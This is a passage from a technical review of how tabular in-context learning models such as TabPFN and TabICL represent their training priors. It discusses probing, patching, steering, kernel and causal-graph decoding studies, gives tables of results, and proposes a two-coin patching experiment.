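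Released tabular models also differ in their priors. According to *Seldon TFM family* (2026), TabICL adds ensembles of decision trees to the kind of causal models that generate TabPFN's training data, while TabDPT trains on real tables. In *Mitra*, Zhang, Maddix and colleagues (2025) chose a mixture of synthetic priors based on how diverse and distinctive the priors were and how accurate the resulting model was on real data. Differences between such models are hard to trace to the prior because their architectures and training budgets usually differ too.

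Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) removed that problem in *Shaping the Prior* by training the same six-layer nanoTabPFN on 40,000 datasets from each of several priors, with the same optimiser and budget. Their own prior, O'Prior, can combine neural networks, trees, Gaussian processes and time series within one causal graph. It also adds missing values, noise and differences between context and query rows.

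The choice of prior had a large effect on classification performance. On 21 real datasets, the average area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance) was 0.576 with the original TabPFN generator, 0.791 with the TabICL version 2 generator, and 0.819 with the full O'Prior. A simpler variant of O'Prior, which mixed function types but left out the added irregularities, reached 0.834.

Bouadi and colleagues also probed the networks. They passed the same seven real datasets through each one and trained a linear classifier to predict the class labels from the activations at every layer. The table gives its accuracy at the last layer.

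| Dataset | O'Prior | TabICL version 2 prior | Original TabPFN prior | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Ionosphere | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Segment | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Diabetes | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Blood | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Credit-g | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Breast cancer | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Accuracy rose strongly with depth for O'Prior on the first three datasets, while the other trained networks ended close to the untrained network or below it. Bouadi and colleagues conclude that the prior determines the internal abstractions a network learns.

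This is the right comparison for studying a prior, with matched networks and identical data, but probing for class labels reveals little about the prior. The networks have to predict those labels, so a network that predicts them better will probably make them easier to read near its output, and the probe may be measuring accuracy again.

The training budget was also small, so some of the differences in the table may reflect how quickly a network learns from each prior, and those would shrink with more training. On a second set of 31 datasets, the network with the original TabPFN prior scored 0.519, barely above chance, although the released TabPFN became known for its accuracy after much longer training on that kind of prior. Bouadi and colleagues did no patching, so their study does not show which of the differences affect predictions. Sharma and colleagues cite the study, together with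 *From Synthetic Priors to Model Behavior* by Zhao, Thompson and colleagues (2026), as evidence that the synthetic prior shapes what tabular models learn.

### Networks that receive or output a prior

Some recent networks take information about the prior as an input. In *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026) place 20 related datasets before the one to be predicted. In their simplest experiment, each dataset has eight slopes, which are drawn from normal distributions with variance 1 and mean μ. All the datasets in a sequence share the same μ, which is drawn uniformly between −8 and 8 for each new sequence. The 20 datasets contain 160 slopes, enough to estimate μ with a standard error of about 0.08.

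On linear regression, the network's predictions closely matched those of an exact hierarchical method that also had to infer μ. When μ lay outside the training range and the target dataset was small, the network did better than the exact method, which assigns such values zero probability. So its learned prior over μ seems to extend beyond the training prior, much as the regression transformers generalised beyond their finite lists. Zhu and colleagues evaluated the predictive distributions but did not report where the network represents μ.

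Their design would make that question much easier to study. Replacing the 20 datasets changes the prior for the target dataset without changing the weights, so ordinary patching applies. An experimenter could run two prefixes, with μ = 2 and μ = −2, before the same three target examples. Three examples leave at least five of the eight slope directions undetermined, and along those directions the exact estimate depends only on μ. A patch that carried μ should therefore reverse that part of the estimate. But μ comes from the context in this network, and the uniform distribution from −8 to 8, which serves as the prior here, is still somewhere in the weights.

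*Prior Learning Through Transformers* (Dakov, 2026) describes a network that reads a set of related tasks and outputs a distribution over the parameters of their shared prior. For linear regression and hierarchical Gaussian processes, its estimates were close to those of exact or nearly exact methods. The reported tests cover these outputs and their usefulness for optimisation. Like a prefix, an explicit output describes the prior behind the given tasks, but it does not show how the network stores its own assumptions about which priors are likely.

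### The missing experiment

None of these studies patched activations between two networks with different priors while holding the context fixed. The fair-coin program is simple enough for this experiment. The experimenter would train a network with the fair coin, then continue training one copy with the fair coin and another with the coin that chooses the long lengthscale one time in ten. Both copies would start from the same network because a patch between separately trained networks could fail just because they use different coordinates. A third copy, trained further with the fair coin on different random data, would show how much two networks differ when their priors are the same.

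The contexts have to be short. With a query at 0.4 and no noise, these are the exact predictions:

| Context | Fair coin | Biased coin |
|---|---|---|
| Label 1 at 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Labels 1 and 1 at 0 and 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Labels 1 and −1 at 0 and 0.2 | −0.16 | −0.16 |

The experimenter would first check that the networks reproduce these numbers, then run both on the same context and insert the biased network's latent into the fair one, layer by layer. If the prior has already affected the latent at that layer, the first prediction should move from 0.56 to 0.22 and the second from 0.86 to 0.50, while the third should not move. The earliest layer where this happens is the informative one, since inserting the latent at the last layer would produce these changes in any case.

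The experimenter could then narrow the location further by replacing the fair network's weights with the biased network's, one layer at a time, and running the same three contexts after each swap. The prior would be in a single layer if swapping that layer produced the whole pattern, and spread across the network if every layer contributed a little.

Bayes' rule also predicts that changing the coin lowers the log-odds of the long lengthscale by log 9, about 2.20, in every context. The experimenter could therefore search the fair network for a direction along which one fixed shift reproduces the biased network's predictions for all three contexts, and for others not used in the search. Finding such a direction would let the experimenter edit the prior without retraining.

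## What studies of released tabular models found

The experiment with two coins needs the program that generated the training data. *Is One Layer Enough?* (Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026) examined six released tabular models, but only the first TabPFN and TabICL come with that program. Even with the program, nobody can compute exact posteriors under a prior made of random causal models, so there is no correct answer to compare the activations with. Researchers have instead mostly studied how released models turn a context into a prediction, and whether they encode a property of the context in the same way every time.

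### Two rules with the same accuracy

Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, compared TabPFN version 2, TabICL version 2 and Mitra, which are about equally accurate on the study's 49 classification datasets. For each model, they looked for a simple rule that reproduces the model's predictions from its activations.

In TabPFN, the rule is a weighted vote. At layer 9 (the layers run from 0 to 11), each query row attends sharply to a few context rows. If wᵢ is its attention weight on context row i, the vote gives class c the probability

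p(c) = Σ wᵢ, summed over the context rows with label c

These probabilities had a correlation of 0.89 with TabPFN's own. When Biloš and colleagues made all the weights at layer 9 equal, accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49. A vote with equal weights always chooses the most common class, which gives an accuracy of 0.49.

The vote is a kernel smoother, like the attention layers that Tsai and colleagues described, but its similarity measure depends on the context. Distances between rows at layer 8 explain about half the variation in the attention weights at layer 9. The final layer is a poor place to measure this similarity, because nearest neighbours there agree with TabPFN's predictions on only about half the test rows.

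TabICL follows a different rule, and none of its layers attends sharply. Biloš and colleagues averaged the final representations of the context rows in each class, then assigned each query to the class with the nearest average. This method's accuracy was 0.854, compared with 0.864 for the full model. Much of the structure appears early, since a nearest-neighbour classifier reaches 0.824 after the network that compresses each row into a vector and one further block.

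The next table gives the accuracy of each rule on each model's frozen activations.

| Model | Full model | Vote | Nearest class average | Five nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN version 2 | 0.854 | 0.804 | 0.523 | 0.547 |
| TabICL version 2 | 0.864 | 0.470 | 0.854 | 0.856 |
| Mitra | 0.860 | 0.815 | 0.769 | 0.789 |

Using TabICL's rule on TabPFN lowers the score by 33 points, and using TabPFN's rule on TabICL lowers it by 40. Equally accurate models can therefore keep their learned similarity in different places. The construction of Yan and colleagues puts the lengthscale in the query and key matrices. An experimenter who looked for a kernel there might find something in TabPFN's layer 9 but miss its counterpart in TabICL. In both models, the similarity between two rows changes with the context, but the weights that compute it are fixed and could reflect the prior.

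The vote only approximates TabPFN, trailing it by 5 points on average, although Biloš and colleagues had set a tolerance of 3. They report that the vote met all their criteria on 40 of the 49 datasets, which implies an average gap of at least about 14 points on the other nine. Its correlation with TabPFN's probabilities also drops from 0.93 for two classes to 0.80 for ten. Biloš and colleagues say the rules describe the models' behaviour, not their internal computation. The rules did correctly predict some failures. For example, flipping the labels of the most-attended context rows damaged TabPFN's predictions, as it should if those rows dominate a vote.

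Another result makes it doubtful that layer 9 is the only route from the context labels to the prediction. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) replaced single blocks with an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant). In TabPFN version 2, only the first block was critical, and replacing any other lowered the area under the ROC curve by at most 0.043. If the map acts on each position separately, it cannot collect labels from other rows, so other layers must be able to do most of the collecting. Equal attention may do more damage than a missing layer because it writes the average context label into every query, and later layers then process that average as if it were ordinary label information.

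### Early predictions and redundant layers

Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger studied TabPFN versions 1, 2 and 2.5, the first version of TabICL, and two sizes of LimiX. For each layer, they further trained a copy of the model's output decoder on synthetic data so that it could make predictions from that layer. On 49 binary classification datasets, these decoders predicted well from early layers in all six models.

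This seems to contradict Biloš and colleagues, whose linear probes on TabPFN version 2 stayed near chance through most of the network and then jumped from 0.47 to 0.78 between layers 8 and 9. The results probably differ because the two groups trained their readouts differently. Biloš and colleagues trained each probe on the context rows and tested it on the query rows. But a context row's activations contain that row's own label, so a probe can succeed in training by reading the label directly, which doesn't work on query rows because their activations don't contain their labels. Balef and colleagues avoided this problem in their own linear probes by training only on query rows. The layer at which a prediction appears to form therefore depends partly on the readout.

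Balef and colleagues also found long runs of layers with very similar outputs, and suggest that these layers repeat overlapping computations to refine the prediction. To test this, they trained a network that applies one layer repeatedly, and it performed about as well as a six-layer model with 20% of the parameters. The constructions of Kang and Yan and their colleagues also repeat the same update with the same constants in each layer. A looped network has only one set of layer weights, plus the weights that encode the input and decode the output, so it cannot divide its prior among several layers. This would make it convenient for the experiment with two coins. The looped network's performance does not show that a six-layer network stores a copy of the same prior in every layer.

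The evidence that layers are redundant comes mostly from averages over datasets. *Towards Understanding Layer Contributions in Tabular In-Context Learning Models* (2025) found that the later layers of TabICL and the first TabPFN were not critical to performance. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) points out that average accuracy can hide the inputs that benefit from later layers, and that activations keep changing after the predicted class has settled.

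The area under the ROC curve, which Balef and colleagues used, is also a limited measure for studying priors because it depends only on how a model ranks the test rows. A prior might shrink every log-odds by the same factor, which would not change the score. An early layer could therefore get a perfect score before the prior had fully affected the probabilities.

### Regression coefficients that a probe could not read across contexts

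Sharma and colleagues used a single linear probe to read the frequency of many different contexts, first in TabPFN 2.5 and later in TabPFN 3, TabICL version 2 and TabSwift. Two other groups looked for different quantities in TabPFN and concluded that it has no encoding shared across contexts.

In *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026) ran TabPFN version 2 on datasets of the form z = αx + βy, each with its own α and β. They joined the activations of all rows into one vector per dataset, then trained a probe to predict α and β. The probe did badly even on its training data.

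They then merged the datasets into one large context and added a column indicating which pair of coefficients applied to each row. This time the probe read the activations of a single row, excluding the token for the added column, and recovered the coefficients well from layer 6 onwards. Gupta, Sethi and Kumar infer that TabPFN encodes coefficients differently for each context. They also suspect that the successful probe detects a signature of each pair rather than decoding the coefficients. This is plausible, because attention across columns can copy the indicator into the other tokens, and the probe can then learn which pair goes with each indicator value. Testing the probe on pairs it had never seen would show whether they are right.

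The second study, *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), tried to change the behaviour of the regression version of TabPFN 2.5 on data of the form y = ab + c. The researchers compared activations for normal rows with those for the same rows with b set to zero, and averaged the difference over 512 rows. Adding this average vector to the activations on new rows, a technique called steering, should have made predictions more multiplicative. It had almost no effect at any strength up to ten, and random and shuffled vectors had almost none either. The researchers attribute the failure to in-context learning. In their view, TabPFN works out the relation between columns by attending to the particular context it is given, and has no general direction for "multiply".

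The steering experiment is a weak test of that claim. Setting b to zero changes a row's label by ab, which is as often positive as negative. The change has a typical size of 1, but its average over 512 rows is only about 0.04 in either direction, so averaging cancels most of the signal the vector was meant to capture. The researchers also added the vector at the first layer, before the network has done much with the context. The frequency signal that Sharma and colleagues found in TabPFN 2.5 was clearest much deeper in the network. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues call the result preliminary and suggest repeating it with trained probes.

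### Testing explanations for the conflict

The coefficient probe is harder to dismiss, but it differs from the frequency probe in several ways, and each could explain some of the disagreement.

The two groups prepared the activations differently. One group joined the token activations into a single vector, which has 57,600 entries for 100 rows, three tokens per row and 192 coordinates per token. Each entry belongs to a fixed row number, even though row order is arbitrary and row 17 may contain different inputs in every dataset. Sharma and colleagues averaged over positions instead, and they used the same grid of inputs for every sinusoid.

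Finding out whether TabPFN has a shared encoding of coefficients requires a linear probe on activations averaged over rows. Joining the rows end to end does not test this. Suppose the activations contained x, y and the predicted z for every row, but no summary of the dataset. The coefficients could be calculated exactly from these values, but not with a linear probe. With one input column, for instance, the slope is z/x, and a linear probe cannot divide. Averaging would not help, since αx averages to about zero over rows if the inputs are centred. A linear probe on the averaged activations would therefore succeed only if the network had computed and stored something like the average of xz.

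The poor fit to the training data is itself suspicious. A linear probe with more weights than training examples can normally fit any targets exactly, even from random activations, unless regularization or early stopping prevents it. So unless Gupta, Sethi and Kumar used tens of thousands of datasets, the failure probably has to do with how they fitted the probe.

Normalisation is another possible explanation that fits the observed pattern, but its effect is too small. TabPFN's software rescales the labels, which makes a dataset with coefficients 1 and 2 indistinguishable from one with coefficients 2 and 4. In the merged context, a single rescaling applies to all the pairs, which preserves their relative sizes. But if α and β are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the information that survives rescaling each dataset separately would still allow an R² of up to π/4, or about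 0.79, for each coefficient. Rescaling the labels does not change frequency at all.

A coefficient also belongs to a particular column, whereas the frequency of a sinusoid describes the whole dataset. TabPFN version 2 adds a positional signal to its column tokens, so it might encode the same coefficient differently in different columns. Biloš and colleagues found that setting the weight matrix that produces this signal to zero did not reduce accuracy, so one could repeat the coefficient probe on the edited model.

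Averaging over rows can limit a probe's accuracy here too. Suppose a network treats all columns alike and its two inputs are drawn from the same distribution. The label token, averaged over rows, then doesn't identify which coefficient belongs to which column. A probe that reads only that token can do no better than predict the average of the two coefficients for each column, which limits R² to 0.5 when the coefficients are independent. A better design would average each column's token over the rows, then train one probe to predict any column's coefficient from that column's averaged token.

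Column preprocessing complicates all such experiments. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues explain that the regressor's default software adds a transformed copy of every column and one extra "fingerprint" column, then packs the columns into tokens three at a time (two at a time in version 2). Three features become seven columns and fill three tokens, so a token does not correspond to a feature. Yet the same paper labels the three tokens a, b and c, and reports that removing c changes the prediction by only 1%. That would be strange if the token held feature c, which contributes half the variance of y. If the columns stay in their original order, the third token contains only the fingerprint, which would explain why removing it has so little effect.

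The coefficient probe most likely failed because of the joined activations, perhaps together with the positional signal. Preprocessing is a less likely cause, since datasets drawn from the same distribution undergo nearly the same transformation. Nobody has yet applied the two probing methods to the same quantity in the same release, so the results of Sharma and colleagues and of Gupta, Sethi and Kumar do not directly contradict each other.

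Comparing layers between studies also requires caution, because the studies report different layer counts for TabPFN 2.5. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues report 18 layers for the regressor, citing a Prior Labs model card that lists 18 for regression and 24 for classification. Sharma and colleagues describe 24 blocks in the TabPFN 2.5 model they tested on numerical labels. The model card makes 18 the better-supported figure for the standard regressor. Sharma and colleagues may have used the classifier's transformer or another checkpoint, or their figure may be wrong. The layer count affects comparisons of relative depth, since block 12 is halfway through a 24-layer network but two-thirds of the way through an 18-layer one.

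The released models also change quickly. *Local subspace encoding for spectral prediction* (Beurier, Reiter and colleagues, 2026) was comparing TabPFN versions 2.5, 3 and 3.5 by October 2026, but much of the detailed evidence about TabPFN's internals still comes from version 2.

### Decoding causal graphs

TabPFN's training data come from structural causal models, so its prior includes assumptions about which causal graphs are probable as well as how smooth functions are. In *Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?*, Swelam and colleagues (2025) tested whether the activations of TabPFN version 2 contain the graph behind a dataset. They froze the network and trained a decoder to predict, for every pair of columns, whether one directly causes the other. The decoder has 3.6 million trainable weights and was trained for 100,000 steps, with 32 datasets per step.

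On 500 new datasets with 5 to 20 columns, the decoder ranked the possible edges better than several classical methods and nearly as well as AVICI, a network trained specifically to find causal graphs. The decoder's precision fell as the number of columns grew. It performed best with activations from layers 4 to 6.

A decoder of this size could learn to find causal graphs without much help from TabPFN, just as a nonlinear probe could find frequency in a random network. Swelam and colleagues therefore also trained it on activations from a TabPFN with random weights, the embeddings before TabPFN's first layer, and activations from a copy deliberately made worse at classification. Activations from the original network gave better results than all three, so its training contributed something. The decoder's design had a comparably large effect. Half the rows in each test dataset came from interventions,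 with the altered values flagged, and such data can reveal the direction of an edge that ordinary observations often leave ambiguous.

This result bears on the conflict over shared encodings because one decoder recovered edges from hundreds of contexts it had never seen, even though an edge, like a coefficient, belongs to particular columns. The decoder attended across the rows instead of giving each row number its own weights. TabPFN version 2 must therefore encode at least some information about columns consistently enough for a single decoder to read it, although this decoder is far more flexible than a linear probe.

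The decoder learned to give each edge a probability from its own training set of 3.2 million graphs. Its probabilities also reflect that distribution, so they do not measure TabPFN's prior over graphs. Swelam and colleagues found that accuracy varied between types of graph and suggest that TabPFN's training on small, sparse graphs is the reason. One way to check would be to train a second decoder on a different mixture of graphs and see whether the pattern persists.

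In *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts and causal steering*, Li, Al Jorf and colleagues (2026) gave TabPFN version 2 data from 300 random linear causal models with 5 to 12 variables. Their main measurement, which needed no decoder, was how well the strength of the label token's attention to each column separated the label's direct causes from the other columns, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

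| Layer | Classifier | Regressor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

By layer 8, direct causes received three times as much attention as indirect causes, and indirect causes received no more attention than unrelated columns did. Nonlinear models showed the same pattern.

The attention may reflect usefulness for prediction rather than causation. Li and colleagues always chose the last variable in the causal order as the label, so no column was an effect of it, and the direct causes were exactly the columns a good predictor needs. The smallest causal coefficient was 0.5. With 150 training rows and noise variance 1, ordinary regression on independent columns would estimate each coefficient with a standard error of about 0.08, so it would find the direct causes almost without error and without any causal knowledge.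 A label from the middle of the graph would be a better test, because its effects would also be useful predictors. Edges between features are also a harder test, and the signal for them was much weaker. Single attention heads were near chance, and a probe that combined all six heads scored between 0.60 and 0.68.

Li and colleagues also steered the model by adding a constant to the attention scores between the label token and the columns that a known graph marks as causes. When the test data came from a changed distribution, steering raised the area under the ROC curve by 0.011 on average, while steering with a random graph brought no gain. The experiment shows that researchers can give TabPFN version 2 a causal assumption without retraining it. It does not show where the model represents the assumptions it already had, because Li and colleagues supplied the graph themselves.

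### Making the kernel explicit

A user who wants to inspect a kernel can try to decode one from a frozen network or build one into the network. Sharma and colleagues tried decoding with their own decoupled-value network. They trained a decoder to turn the network's latent into a spectral density, which Bochner's theorem converts into a kernel. With latents from an untrained network, the error in the kernel was about a hundred times as large. Gaussian processes with the decoded kernels predicted about as well as methods that fit a kernel to each dataset, using roughly one two-hundredth of the computation. Each decoded kernel suits one context, and the network had trained on spectral mixtures, so the result doesn't show what a decoder would find in a released model.

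Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, built a kernel into the first version of TabICL. They replaced its final feed-forward network with a weighted average of the context labels. In one version, called KernelICL-Gaussian, the weight of context row i is proportional to

exp(−γ‖h(x) − h(xᵢ)‖²)

where h(x) is the representation that the network gives row x in this context, and γ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. They then trained the modified network further on 320,000 synthetic datasets. Other versions use a dot product in place of the distance or give equal weight to a fixed number of nearest neighbours.

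The table shows mean accuracy on 55 binary classification datasets. TabICL-MLP is a control that had the same extra training but kept a feed-forward network at the end.

| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| TabICL, ensemble of 32 predictions | 83.33 |
| TabICL, single prediction | 83.05 |
| TabICL-MLP | 82.91 |
| KernelICL, dot product | 82.88 |
| KernelICL, Gaussian | 82.87 |
| KernelICL, nearest neighbours | 82.79 |

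The control separates the effect of the kernel from that of the extra training. The explicit kernel scores 0.03 to 0.12 points lower than TabICL-MLP. The extra training lowers the score by 0.14 points, and giving up the ensemble lowers it by 0.28. The small drop from the kernel fits what Biloš and colleagues found in the second version of TabICL, where predicting from the five nearest neighbours in the final representation worked almost as well as the full model, without any extra training. The drop might be larger for TabPFN version 2, since the same nearest-neighbour rule lowered its score by 31 points, though further training could reduce it.

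The explicit kernel covers only the last step. The representation h comes from the whole network and depends on every label in the context. To compare context rows with queries, Miftachov and colleagues run each context row through the network a second time as if it were a query. The row can then attend to its own labelled copy, so its representation may include its label. Two rows might therefore be close mainly because the network has assigned them to the same class, and the weights would then reveal little about why it did so. On a diabetes dataset, the nearest neighbours resembled each other most in blood glucose and body mass index, the main known risk factors. This is encouraging, but neighbours chosen by predicted risk would probably show the same pattern.

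With the most accurate settings, the weights are also too spread out to examine by hand. For the Gaussian kernel, they are about as spread out as equal weights on 29% of the context rows, or 290 out of 1,000. Restricting each prediction to five neighbours makes it easy to inspect but lowers accuracy to 81.28%, 1.6 points below TabICL-MLP.
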